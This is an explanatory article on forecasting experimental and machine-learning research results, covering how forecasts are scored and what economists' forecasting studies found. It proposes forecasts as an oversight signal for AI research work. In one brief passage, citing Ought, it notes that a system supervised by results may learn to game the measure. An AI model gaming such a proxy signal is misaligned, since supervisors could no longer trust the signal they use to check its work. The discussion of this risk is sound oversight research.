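# Forecasting experimental and machine-learning research results before they are run

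## What is forecast, how forecasts are scored, and why a supervisor would want them

Forecasting a research result means stating what an experiment will find before anyone can know the answer. Researchers do this informally each time they decide what to work on next. Economists have collected written forecasts for about a decade, mostly for experiments on people's behaviour, and computer scientists now ask language models for forecasts, mostly for machine-learning experiments. Once the experiment is over, anyone can check how far the forecast was from the result.

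Suppose a machine-learning team has two ideas for improving a model but only enough computing time to run one. It spends three months building and training one of them and ends with a slightly better score. The team still doesn't know whether it chose well, because the other idea might have doubled the gain or ruined the model.

This makes the choice hard to supervise. A supervisor may want to reward good choices of this kind, whether by a junior researcher or an AI system in training, but the result comes months later, after the chooser has made many more choices. The supervisor also doesn't see how the rejected idea would have turned out, so the result of the chosen idea can't prove whether the choice was right.

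Running every candidate would show which is best, and researchers who study the problem sometimes do this. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had measured results for all sixteen candidates in each pool, so they could calculate "regret", the gain lost by missing the best one. Their 2,653 experiments took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, about 65 hours each, even though most of the models involved were tiny by current standards. A working team can't use that much computing time to calculate its regret. Meanwhile, language models have made ideas easier to generate, so more of them are waiting to be tested, which is slow and expensive.

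The proposal here is to use a forecast of the result as the oversight signal, the information a supervisor uses to tell good work from bad. The supervisor asks a forecaster what each idea would yield and rewards choosing the idea with the better forecast. Forecasts for both the chosen and the rejected idea are available on the day of the choice. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) suggested something close to this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They trained a language model to forecast which of two AI research ideas would perform better, and proposed using it as a reward model (a model whose scores are used to train another model) for systems that generate ideas.

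*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the non-profit research group Ought, gave an earlier answer to the same difficulty. It argued for supervising the steps of an AI system's reasoning instead of its final results, partly because some long-horizon tasks have no results to supervise. Its examples included AI policy and alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). Forecasting still supervises by results, but it uses estimates in place of the actual results. It therefore keeps a danger that Ought saw in supervising by results, that a system may learn to game the measure. But people can eventually run a sample of the experiments and check the forecasts. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* expresses the most hope for automating research that people can evaluate through such empirical feedback or through formal methods.

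Whether the signal would be good enough depends on how accurate the forecasts are and on how accuracy is measured, because the same forecaster can do better on one of the usual scores than on another.

### The forms of a forecast and their scores

In the simplest kind of forecast, the forecaster picks which of two options will do better. Wen and colleagues' forecaster, for example, reads descriptions of two ideas and predicts which will win on more of a given set of benchmarks. These forecasts are scored by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the forecaster picks the option that did better. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

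When there are more than two options, the forecaster can rank them all. The score is then a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, between the predicted and actual orders. It runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

A forecaster can also predict the size of an effect. Economists mostly ask for treatment effects, the difference an intervention makes to the measured outcome compared with a control condition. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk on collecting such forecasts, the economist Eva Vivalt gave the example of predicting whether a cash-transfer programme will raise school enrolment by five percentage points or six. She would also like forecasters to report their uncertainty, ideally as a whole distribution. Her colleague Dean Karlan prefers to ask policymakers the cruder question "Will it work or not?" because they may find it more intuitive. The simplest score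 for a size forecast is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and result, averaged over experiments. The other common score is R-squared, the share of variation that forecasts and results have in common under a straight-line fit, from 0 to 1.

An invented example shows how these scores can differ. Three programmes raise enrolment by 6, 2 and 1 percentage points, and two people forecast the effects.

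| | Cash transfers | School meals | Free uniforms | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation | R-squared | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 6 | 2 | 1 | | | | |
| Forecaster A | 30 | 10 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 points |
| Forecaster B | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.7 points |

Forecaster A ranks the programmes perfectly but gets every effect size wrong by a factor of five. Forecaster B swaps the two weakest programmes and is otherwise nearly right. A ministry that has already decided to fund exactly one programme loses nothing by following A. If it instead funds every programme that raises enrolment by at least eight points, A's forecasts will lead it to fund two that fall short, while B's will correctly lead it to fund none. Similarly, our machine-learning team can choose between two ideas from their ranking alone, but needs effect sizes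 to decide whether either is worth three months.

In real data too, forecasts can get better at ranking results while getting slightly worse at predicting their sizes. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to forecast the effects of changes to the training of a small model, with and without records of experiments on four other models. With the records, the rank correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.78, but the average error also rose, from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text).

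R-squared misses errors of scale, as forecaster A's perfect score shows, because multiplying every forecast by five leaves it unchanged. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, still prefer it to a rank measure because it accounts for how much better one idea is than another. To catch such errors, they also report the slope of a line fitted to forecast changes plotted against actual changes, and they treat a slope below 1 as a sign that the forecaster underestimates.

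That last step needs care. Part of any result is unpredictable, and a sensible forecaster leaves that part out, so good forecasts vary less than results do. When forecasts are regressed on actual results, as here, an ideal forecaster's slope equals R-squared, not 1. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an R-squared of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61. Regressing actual results on forecasts instead gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so actual changes were on average about a fifth smaller than forecast. Both slopes correctly describe the same data, but a supervisor who has only the forecast needs the second.

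Forecasts given as probabilities, such as "80% that the first idea wins", can be scored with the Brier score. It adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a post about a forecasting tournament, gives the example of someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, which scores 0.32. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.5. Probabilities help a supervisor see which forecasts to distrust, provided that confidence tracks accuracy. In *MLE-World* (2026), which trained a language model to predict what machine-learning programs will output, more confident predictions matched the real run more often.

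Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment run twice gives two different scores. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this noise in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of AI systems' research judgment, by re-running 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds. They divided each forecasting error by the typical difference between successive scores in the same project. On that scale, noise alone causes an error of at least 0.21, and using the project's last score as the forecast gives an error of 0.61. A forecaster's error is hard to interpret without a noise floor and a simple baseline like these for comparison.

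Noise also means the question has to specify which number the forecaster should give. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses an unusually strict prompt, which requires the median gain of one specified run and rules out an average over repeated runs, a best case and a confidence score.

### Converting between the scores

Studies that report pairwise accuracy and studies that report correlations seem to have nothing in common to compare. Under one assumption they do. If forecasts and results are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and plotted together they form an oval cloud) with correlation r, then

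pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The psychologist William Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived this conversion to make correlations easier to grasp.

For two ideas drawn at random, the difference between their forecasts and the difference between their results both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the correlation between these differences is again r. The forecaster ranks the two ideas correctly when the differences have the same sign. Scaled to equal spread, the differences can be represented as the projections of one random point in a plane onto two lines through the origin, with an angle of arccos(r) between the lines. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction, so the projections have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π. The forecaster is therefore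 right with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

Wen and colleagues reported pairwise accuracies of 64% on a small set of language-processing ideas and 77% on their full test set. An accuracy of 64% exceeds one half by 0.14, which gives a correlation of sin(0.14π), or about 0.43. For 77%, the correlation is sin(0.27π), or about 0.75. The R-squared values are about 0.18 and 0.56, so a 13-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a threefold difference in R-squared.

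A forecaster who is right about 64% of pairs, the lower figure, orders research ideas about as well as one could order men by height knowing only their fathers' heights. Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at about 0.40 in Karl Pearson's 1896 data, and *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) converts that correlation to 63%.

Bansal and colleagues point out that, under the same normal model with correlation r, the idea with the highest forecast delivers on average a fraction r of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. A team would therefore get about 43% of the best idea's gain at 64% accuracy, and about 75% at 77% accuracy. This is better than the accuracies suggest, because a forecaster's wrong picks are mostly between ideas with similar results, where choosing the worse one loses little.

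This is only a rough aid to comparison. Real gains are often uneven, with many ideas that do nothing and a few that do a lot. The formula also assumes pairs drawn at random from one pool, whereas Wen and colleagues paired ideas from the same paper, used many papers with different goals, and excluded ties. The 64% comes from 45 pairs, so it has a sampling error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the correlation could be anything from roughly zero to nearly 0.8.

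### Research taste, and tests before and after the fact

The supervisor is trying to reward what researchers loosely call research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Forecasting helps most directly with designing experiments, since someone who can predict an experiment's outcome need not spend computing time on it.

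*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) instead defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and trains a model for it using citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes judging what to read. Citations are plentiful, but they record what other scientists took up, which fashion or a famous co-author can affect without changing any experimental result. A forecast of a result can be checked against a firmer answer, but its scope is narrower. A forecaster may know that one method will beat another on a benchmark without knowing whether the benchmark is worth using. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) makes the related point that scientists doing open-ended research must choose a direction before they have any reliable short-term objective to measure it by.

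How much a test of forecasting proves depends heavily on whether the results existed before the forecast. A retrospective test uses existing results, usually from published papers, while a prospective test runs the experiment after the forecast. Retrospective tests are far cheaper because others have already paid for the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that most dedicated evaluations of research judgment are retrospective.

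A language model tested on published results may be recalling them rather than forecasting, because its training data may include the papers. Testers therefore use results published after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date on which its training data end. Wen and colleagues required every test pair to include at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the cut-off of the model they trained, and let its search tool retrieve only earlier papers. The same test may not work for a newer model with a later cut-off, because its training data may include the whole test.

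A cut-off doesn't remove the bias in which experiments get published. Authors mostly publish methods that beat the alternatives, so a model could score well by spotting which of two descriptions is the authors' own method. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this with a further test on 35 ideas whose results nobody had put online. The model could not have recalled those results, although they already existed when it made its forecasts. A strictly prospective test also prevents anyone from adjusting the questions or prompts to suit the answers, because the answers don't exist yet.

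Once people know a result, hindsight can make it seem obvious. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a large study of American soldiers and listed several findings, each with a plausible explanation. One was that men from the countryside were in better spirits than city men because they were more used to hardship. He then revealed that the study had found the opposite in every case. *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, published in Behavioral Scientist, retells the episode to show why a forecast has to be recorded before the result is known.

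### The 2019 case for collecting forecasts

*Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019), a short article by three economists, argues for routinely collecting forecasts of research results. It starts from the problem of hindsight. Scientists judge a new finding partly by how surprising it is, but they rarely write down beforehand what the field expected, and once they know the result, they can't report that expectation accurately even if they try. A forecast recorded in advance lets them measure how surprising the result is.

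Forecasts can also make a null result more informative. Journals are reluctant to print a study that finds no effect. But if experts expected a programme to raise enrolment by six points and a careful trial finds zero, give or take two, the trial shows that the experts were wrong, even though it found nothing by the usual benchmark of no effect. For this use, researchers should not see the forecasts until they finish their analysis. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that the three economists set up to gather forecasts, keeps a time-stamped record of who saw what.

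Their remaining argument, the most relevant to a supervisor, is that forecasts can help researchers choose which ideas to test. They imagine researchers helping a city recruit a more diverse police force, with a dozen ideas for reaching applicants but a sample large enough to test only three. If the team has tracked its members' forecasts for years, it can give more weight to those with good records and use the combined forecast to narrow the list. Past studies alone may be a poor guide. Vivalt found that when a programme's effect was predicted from a database of earlier evaluations, the expected error was larger than the effect itself.

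DellaVigna and colleagues give two rules for cutting the list, which can conflict. One is to drop the ideas that forecasters expect to fail, and the other is to favour those with the most "value of information", meaning those whose results would do most to change a decision. Suppose everyone forecasts a gain of three points for one recruitment letter, while forecasts for another average one point and range from minus five to plus twelve. A city that must send a letter tomorrow should send the first, but a team choosing what to test may do better with the second, because the trial could uncover a large gain and the city can drop the letter if it fails. A supervisor who rewards only the higher average forecast will push researchers towards the first letter.

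Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, raised a related worry when Behavioral Scientist asked him about forecasting platforms. He said that experts can agree and still be wrong, and that science still needs an environment that values iconoclasts.

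## One experiment, many forecasters: the DellaVigna and Pope study

Two of the three economists who made that case in 2019 had already collected forecasts on a large scale. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked academics, students and online workers to predict how well different incentives would work in a single experiment. Because everyone made predictions about the same results, the study is unusually good for comparing forecasters.

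The journal article followed two working papers with the same title, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) and DellaVigna and Pope (2017). These contain the detailed figures and differ mainly in how they model the forecasts. Their main findings match the article's, including that the average of the expert forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

### The experiment and the forecasters

The experiment took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received $1 for taking part. The 18 treatments differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions, which described a bonus or some other encouragement. With 9,861 workers, or about 550 per treatment, the average score in each treatment had a standard error of only 23 to 32 points.

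DellaVigna and Pope ran the experiment in May 2015 and in July invited 314 academics to forecast its results, most of them drawn from the programmes of behavioural-economics conferences. Of these, 208 completed the forecasts. Each expert saw the average scores in three benchmark treatments and used a slider to predict the other 15. Five forecasters, picked at random, would each win $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error, a rule that rewards forecasters for stating the scores they actually expect. A typical expert, if picked, would have won about $750.

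The test wasn't strictly prospective, because the results already existed, but the two economists didn't look at them until September, after the experts had answered. The slider's range of 1,000 to 2,500 did reveal a little about the results, because an assistant had checked that every result lay at least 200 points inside those limits.

Essentially the same survey went to 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers who had not taken part in the experiment. The results, with the experts' average forecasts, were as follows.

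| What workers were offered or told | Average score | Experts' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,521 | benchmark |
| 40 cents regardless of score | 1,602 | 1,709 |
| No bonus, "please try as hard as you can" | 1,740 | 1,757 |
| No bonus, will see how they did against others | 1,761 | 1,850 |
| No bonus, many others scored over 2,000 | 1,848 | 1,877 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 |
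| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 | 1,967 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 1,894 |
| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,918 | 1,997 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, four weeks later | 1,970 | 1,895 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 1,941 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, two weeks later | 2,004 | 1,933 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | benchmark |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,057 |
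| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 | 1,955 |
| 40 cents, lost if below 2,000 points | 2,155 | 2,002 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | benchmark |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 | 2,007 |

### Single experts and the average of all of them

The experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores. It was off by 93 points on average, about 5% of the mean score. A single expert was typically off by 169 points, or almost 9% (the 2016 working paper gives 8%).

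The average forecast beat 96% of the experts across all 15 treatments, but far fewer on any single treatment. On a typical treatment, 37% of experts were closer than the average forecast, and on the 4-cent bonus, two thirds were. Different experts did well on different treatments, while the average forecast was rarely far off.

The average forecast puts 88 of the 105 pairs of treatments in the right order, a pairwise accuracy of 84%. An employer who used it to pick the best incentive would choose 4 cents per 100 points, which scored 56 points less than the actual best, the 80-cent bonus. The chosen incentive's gain over the average treatment is 77% of the bonus's gain. The rule of thumb from the normal model also gives 77% for a correlation of 0.77, though the exact match is luck.

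The average forecasts also got the sizes of the differences between treatments about right. Regressing the actual scores on the forecasts gives a slope of about 1.1, so where the experts forecast a gap of 100 points between two treatments, the actual gap was about 110 points on average. The forecasts span only 400 points, against 586 for the actual scores, but good forecasts should vary less than results do.

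Individual experts look worse against a simple baseline. Someone who ignored the treatments and set every slider to 1,908, the mean of the three benchmarks, would have been off by 129 points, compared with 169 for the typical expert. DellaVigna and Pope instead compare the experts with random guesses spread evenly between 1,500 and 2,200, which are easier to beat because they are off by 224 points. The flat forecast can't rank the treatments, however, while a typical expert's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the true one. Most experts did know something about which incentives work better, but their forecasts were so noisy that they were less accurate than the flat one.

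### Why averaging helps, and what it can't remove

Suppose that every forecast of a treatment is the true result, plus a bias that all forecasters share, plus noise private to each forecaster. Averaging k forecasts leaves the result and the shared bias as they were. If the noise is independent between forecasters, its variance falls to a k-th of what it was, so

expected squared error = bias² + noise variance / k

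with both terms averaged over the treatments.

The study's figures are enough to fill in the formula. A single expert's mean squared error was 49,822, and that of the average of all 208 was 12,606. The difference, 37,216, is exactly the variance of the experts' forecasts around their own average. Treating these experts as the whole population gives:

| Forecasts averaged | Bias² | Noise variance / k | Expected squared error | Square root, in points |
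|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,606 | 37,216 | 49,822 | 223 |
| 5 | 12,606 | 7,443 | 20,049 | 142 |
| 200 | 12,606 | 186 | 12,792 | 113 |

DellaVigna and Pope checked the effect of group size directly by drawing 1,500 random groups of experts and averaging each group's forecasts. The mean squared error was 20,081 for groups of five and 14,430 for groups of 20. The formula gives 14,467 for groups of 20.

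Asking five experts instead of one removes 60% of the squared error, and asking another 195 removes a further 15%. Adding more such experts would not remove the remaining quarter. About 750 of that remaining 12,606 is sampling error in the measured scores, which no forecaster could have predicted. Most of the rest comes from four treatments that the experts underrated: the bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points and the three bonuses for reaching 2,000 points.

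Some of these shared mistakes came from theory. In the companion paper on the experiment itself, DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, report three expectations that a sizeable share of the experts held and the data contradicted:

- Crowd-out, the idea that a tiny payment undermines people's willingness to work for nothing. In fact 1 cent per 1,000 points raised the score from 1,521 to 1,883.
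- Probability weighting, the idea that people overrate small chances. On average the experts expected a 1% chance of $1 to work better than a 50% chance of 2 cents, and it worked worse.
- Pure altruism, on which workers care how much the charity receives. The experts forecast that a tenfold donation would add 103 points, but it added 11.

Behavioural economists, standard economists and psychologists made similar forecasts, so a panel drawn from all three fields would still have made most of these errors. The formula also overstates the benefit of averaging forecasts from colleagues, because five people who have read the same papers and discussed the question probably share some of what it treats as private noise.

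### Levels and ranks

The two economists' own model divides the error into three parts:

forecast = result + treatment error + forecaster's offset + private noise

The treatment error is the same for every forecaster, as when the whole profession misjudges one incentive. The offset is the same for all 15 of a person's forecasts, since that person may be optimistic or pessimistic about how hard people work. The private noise differs from forecast to forecast, and some people have more of it than others. The model also assumes that forecasters start with no expectation, so they report the signal they receive without pulling it towards the average. This assumption seems reasonable for people who would have been more accurate if they had given the same forecast for every treatment.

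Averaging over people reduces the private noise and the differences between their offsets. It doesn't reduce the treatment errors, or an offset that people have in common. Ranking one person's forecasts removes the offset completely, because adding 200 points to all of them leaves their order unchanged. This explains why the experts' lead over the other groups depends on the score:

| Group | Mean absolute error, individual | Mean absolute error, group average | Rank correlation, individual | Rank correlation, group average |
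|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

A typical online worker's forecasts were further off than random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 points, but they ranked the treatments about as well as a typical professor's. A quarter of the workers gave forecasts that were at least 200 points too low on average. DellaVigna and Pope suspect this was because the survey's sliders started towards the left.

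The average of the workers' forecasts ranked the treatments almost perfectly. Averages from random groups of 208 workers still reached a rank correlation of 0.94, so the larger number of workers doesn't explain the result. Estimates in the 2016 working paper suggest a reason. The typical treatment error, which a group's forecasters share, was 107 points among the experts and 67 among everyone else. The experts had smaller offsets (77 points against 167) and less private noise (175 against 242). A single expert therefore predicts a score better than a single non-expert, but experts share more of their mistakes, and averaging many forecasts removes nearly all the error that isn't shared. In groups of only five, the rank correlations were nearly the same, at 0.65 for the experts and 0.68 for the workers.

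The theories the experts misjudged also made their ranking of the treatments less accurate. Their average forecast put three treatments four or five places away from their true rank: the bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, the 1% lottery and the larger donation. By Spearman's formula, these three account for 59% of the gap between the experts' correlation of 0.83 and a perfect score. The workers may have done better because they had never heard of crowd-out, but there is no way to confirm this from the study.

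To fit the model in 2017, DellaVigna and Pope assumed just two types of forecaster. The accurate type is 25 points too low on average, with private noise of 163 points, and the inaccurate type is 193 points too low, with noise of 358. They estimated that 89% of the experts but only 32% of the online workers were of the accurate type. The model reproduces the experts' individual rank correlation of 0.41, which the 2016 version had put at 0.62. But it underestimates how consistent the workers' errors were. Workers who were far off on one treatment tended to be far off on others, with a correlation of 0.33 between the errors, while the model gives only 0.15.

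### Finding the good forecasters

Credentials did not help identify a good forecaster to rely on when a crowd isn't available. The least-cited experts were the most accurate. Associate professors were off by 24 points more than assistant professors, and full professors by 16 more, though these gaps shrank and were no longer statistically significant once the regression included citations and field.

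Knowledge of the topic made no difference either. DellaVigna and Pope recorded whether each expert had written a paper on the subject of each treatment, then compared each expert's forecasts on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Errors were 7 points larger on familiar subjects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 9 points. About half the experts had used Mechanical Turk in their own research, and they did no better than the others. Among the online workers, those who first spent ten minutes pressing the keys made slightly worse forecasts than those who spent the time listing economics blogs. Offering workers a larger and more certain reward for accuracy had no effect.

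A track record did help predict accuracy, even when it consisted of a single forecast. The 4-cent bonus made a convenient test question because the benchmarks narrow the answer to a small range. Paying 1 cent per 100 points produced 2,029 points and paying 10 cents produced 2,175, so 4 cents should fall in between. Forecasters who came 100 points closer on this question had average errors on the other 14 treatments that were lower by 31 points among online workers, 24 among students and 10 among experts. Most other groups of treatments could also serve as the test question, so the skill isn't just interpolating between two numbers.

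DellaVigna and Pope then used the 4-cent answer, together with stated confidence, time spent and similar measures, to predict who would forecast well. They fitted the prediction on nine tenths of the forecasters in a group and applied it to the remaining tenth, rotating until they had covered everyone. This kept forecasters from being selected because of their own luck on the other treatments. On the 14 treatments, the fifth of students predicted to do best had an average error of 148 points, against 175 for all experts. The fifth of online workers chosen the same way had an average error of 189, against 272 for all workers. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged forecasts in groups of 20, the selected students were off by 76 points, the selected workers by 82 and unselected experts by 101.

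Selecting among the experts barely reduced the error, which was 173 for the best fifth. Experts differed less from each other, and an expert's error on one treatment was only weakly correlated with their error on the next (0.09).

These gains are in absolute error, and part of them comes from screening out people who forecast too low on every treatment. Accuracy on the 4-cent bonus was a much weaker guide to how well forecasters ranked the treatments. In the 2016 working paper, being 100 points closer on the bonus went with a rank correlation about 0.03 higher among online workers and 0.02 higher among students, with no reliable difference among experts. If forecasters are needed to choose between options, it is therefore better to test them on that task.

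The experts didn't foresee much of this. In the survey, they also guessed how many of the 15 forecasts various groups would get within 100 points. Their guess for themselves, about six, was roughly right, and they correctly expected MBA students and online workers to have larger errors. But they expected the 15 most-cited experts to do better than the rest, and those experts did worse. They expected PhD students to do worse than professors, but the students did at least as well. They also wrongly thought that trying the task would help the online workers. A research group that uses seniority to choose whose forecast to trust would be relying on the same mistaken beliefs.

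### Fifteen versions of one task

The study had 1,435 forecasters but only 15 results to forecast. The large number of forecasters makes the comparisons between groups precise for these treatments, but it doesn't show whether they would hold for other treatments. If the 15 treatments were a random sample of possible incentives, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' correlation of 0.77 would run from about 0.43 to 0.92. The workers' lead in ranking, 0.95 against 0.83, also depends on the positions of a few treatments.

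The treatments were also unusually easy to compare. They differed only in a paragraph of instructions, and the forecasters had three measured results to base their guesses on. Two competing research ideas may differ in every detail, and usually nobody has measured anything close to either, which should make them harder to forecast. Expertise might also help more with research ideas, since a layperson can guess that more money produces more key presses but can't guess much about an unfamiliar technical method. DellaVigna and Pope warn that experts might have an advantage in settings with more economic or institutional detail. They also caution that their forecasters spent only minutes on judgments that researchers sometimes run pilot studies to make.

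In a later study, *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts to forecast how far experimental results would change when the participants or the task changed. The original results replicated almost perfectly and held across demographic groups, more so than the experts expected. They changed much more with a different task, mostly because the new task added noise. Assuming that the results would be fully stable predicted the outcome very well, while the experts' forecasts were "not that informative". Evidently, forecasters can rank the treatments within one task without knowing how far the results will carry over to another.

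## Forecasts collected across many social-science studies

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) measured forecast accuracy across all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. To post a project, a researcher writes a short survey that describes the study and asks respondents to predict its results. In surveys open in 2024, respondents predicted, for example, how regular cash payments affect people in Chicago, how non-compete agreements affect workers, and whether nudges reduce household water use in southern Spain.

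More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts on 1,482 key questions, or about 36 per question. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of the projects, which covered about 34,000 of the forecasts. For judging forecasts in general, the number of projects matters more than the number of forecasts, but 66 projects is still a much broader base than the key-pressing experiment's 15 treatments.

### Why forecasters expect too much

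On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects. Larger forecasts still generally went with larger effects, and DellaVigna and Vivalt called the average forecast "quite predictive" of the actual effect. When the paper came out, Vivalt advised users of such forecasts to shrink the predicted effects by about half. Under that advice, if forecasters expect a programme to raise school enrolment by six percentage points, a ministry would plan for about three.

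The experts in the key-pressing experiment did not need this correction. They expected the 15 treatments to raise scores by an average of 379 points compared with no bonus, and the actual rise was 420. But they had seen benchmark scores, from which they could judge how large an effect on this task could be. People forecasting the effects of a new programme may have no comparable benchmarks.

Some of the optimism may come from the research that forecasters have read. The paper *How Do Policymakers Update* notes that small trials tend to overestimate effects. Suppose a programme truly raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations, and a trial compares 98 pupils who receive it with 98 who don't. The standard error is about 0.14, so the estimate is statistically significant only if it exceeds 0.28. Every trial of this size that reports a significant benefit therefore overstates it by at least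 40%. A forecaster who remembers mainly these significant results will expect too large an effect.

Null results aren't rare in the public record, however. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) traced 5,057 hypotheses that researchers had entered in an economics registry before they knew the results. Only 42% had public results eight to nine years later, but 64% of those results were null, and the study found little evidence that null results were more likely to be missing. If past research makes forecasters optimistic, that may be due more to which findings they notice than to which ones researchers withhold.

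Forecasters may also overestimate an effect by picturing only the people a programme helps. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend thinking about the distribution of effects before guessing the average. If tutoring raises marks by ten points for a fifth of pupils and does nothing for the rest, its average effect is two points. Someone who imagines a pupil who benefits could easily guess five or more.

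Warnings don't necessarily make forecasters less optimistic. In one experiment, 280 experts forecast the results of a field trial. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and news that a pilot had found a null result didn't change them. The experts may have been right to give a pilot little weight, since pilots are usually small. For example, if an expert expects an effect of 0.20, give or take 0.10, and a pilot finds zero, give or take 0.20, weighting each figure by its precision lowers the forecast only to 0.16. But even a reduction that small would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate.

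Survey design also affects forecasts. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt randomly varied how they asked people to forecast the results of three development studies. People gave higher forecasts when the slider they used covered a wider range. Whether they typed a number or moved a slider made little difference, and neither did whether they answered in raw units or standard deviations.

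Alex Imas and co-authors reported in 2022 that people who judged options side by side expected larger differences between them than people who judged each option separately. A survey that shows two wages together draws attention to the gap, while a worker in the trial usually sees only one. Side-by-side comparison can't explain every error in predicted size, since the key-pressing experts forecast all 15 treatments in one survey and still slightly underestimated the differences. For a supervisor comparing two research ideas, the main risk is overestimating the gap between them, since their order stays the same.

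### Who forecasts well

Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but those who specialised in a study's field did no better than other academics. Familiarity with a topic hadn't helped forecasters in the key-pressing experiment either, and the platform's data cover a much wider range of topics.

The platform also has a paid panel, which the World Bank's Development Impact blog described as just over 60 graduate students, researchers and faculty members who commit to forecasting regularly. Panel members were more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters as a whole were not, so practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. DellaVigna (2025) offered members of a new panel $400 a year and a $300 bonus for high accuracy. The existing panel's greater accuracy could come from the pay, the kind of person who applies, or both.

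Forecasters who said they were more confident were less accurate on average, which Vivalt (2025) attributed to habitually overconfident people. When she and DellaVigna compared each person's forecasts only with that person's other forecasts, the more confident forecasts were slightly more accurate.

Forecasters can each be more accurate when they feel more confident, even if the most confident forecasters are the least accurate. Suppose Ann rates her confidence in two forecasts at 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and they miss by 6 and 5 points. Bob rates his at 8 and 9, and they miss by 13 and 12. Anyone who trusts the highest rating will choose Bob's second forecast, which missed by more than either of Ann's. A supervisor should therefore ask whether a forecaster is more confident than usual, which requires a record of that person's earlier forecasts.

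A person's forecasting accuracy in one study was substantially correlated with their accuracy in others. DellaVigna and Vivalt used this to identify a group of "superforecasters", a term from geopolitical forecasting for people who are consistently much more accurate than most. The correlation is evidence that some of the difference between forecasters is due to skill. With more than 4,700 forecasters making about 11 forecasts each, some would have excellent records by luck alone, but their accuracy would fall in the next study.

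### Shrinking and weighting the forecasts

In the April 2026 revision of the paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt use these findings to design better combined forecasts. They shrink the forecasts and give more weight to those likely to be accurate. Simple textbook versions of these steps show why each one helps.

Suppose that the effects of past programmes averaged 0.10 standard deviations and varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10. Forecasts of these effects were 0.10 too high on average, and also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. If effects and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate for a new programme is

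estimate = average effect + w × (forecast − bias − average effect)

where

w = variance of effects / (variance of effects + variance of noise)

Both variances are 0.01, so w is one half. For a forecast of 0.40, subtracting the bias leaves 0.30, and moving halfway towards the average gives 0.20. A forecast of 0.10 becomes 0.05. With these numbers, the two corrections together halve every forecast, as Vivalt advises. Even an unbiased forecast of 0.30 should shrink to 0.20 to allow for noise.

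In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) took 47 combinations of a development programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicted each study's result from the average of the other studies on the same combination. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, but the mean was 0.170, so a minority of the predictions were far off.

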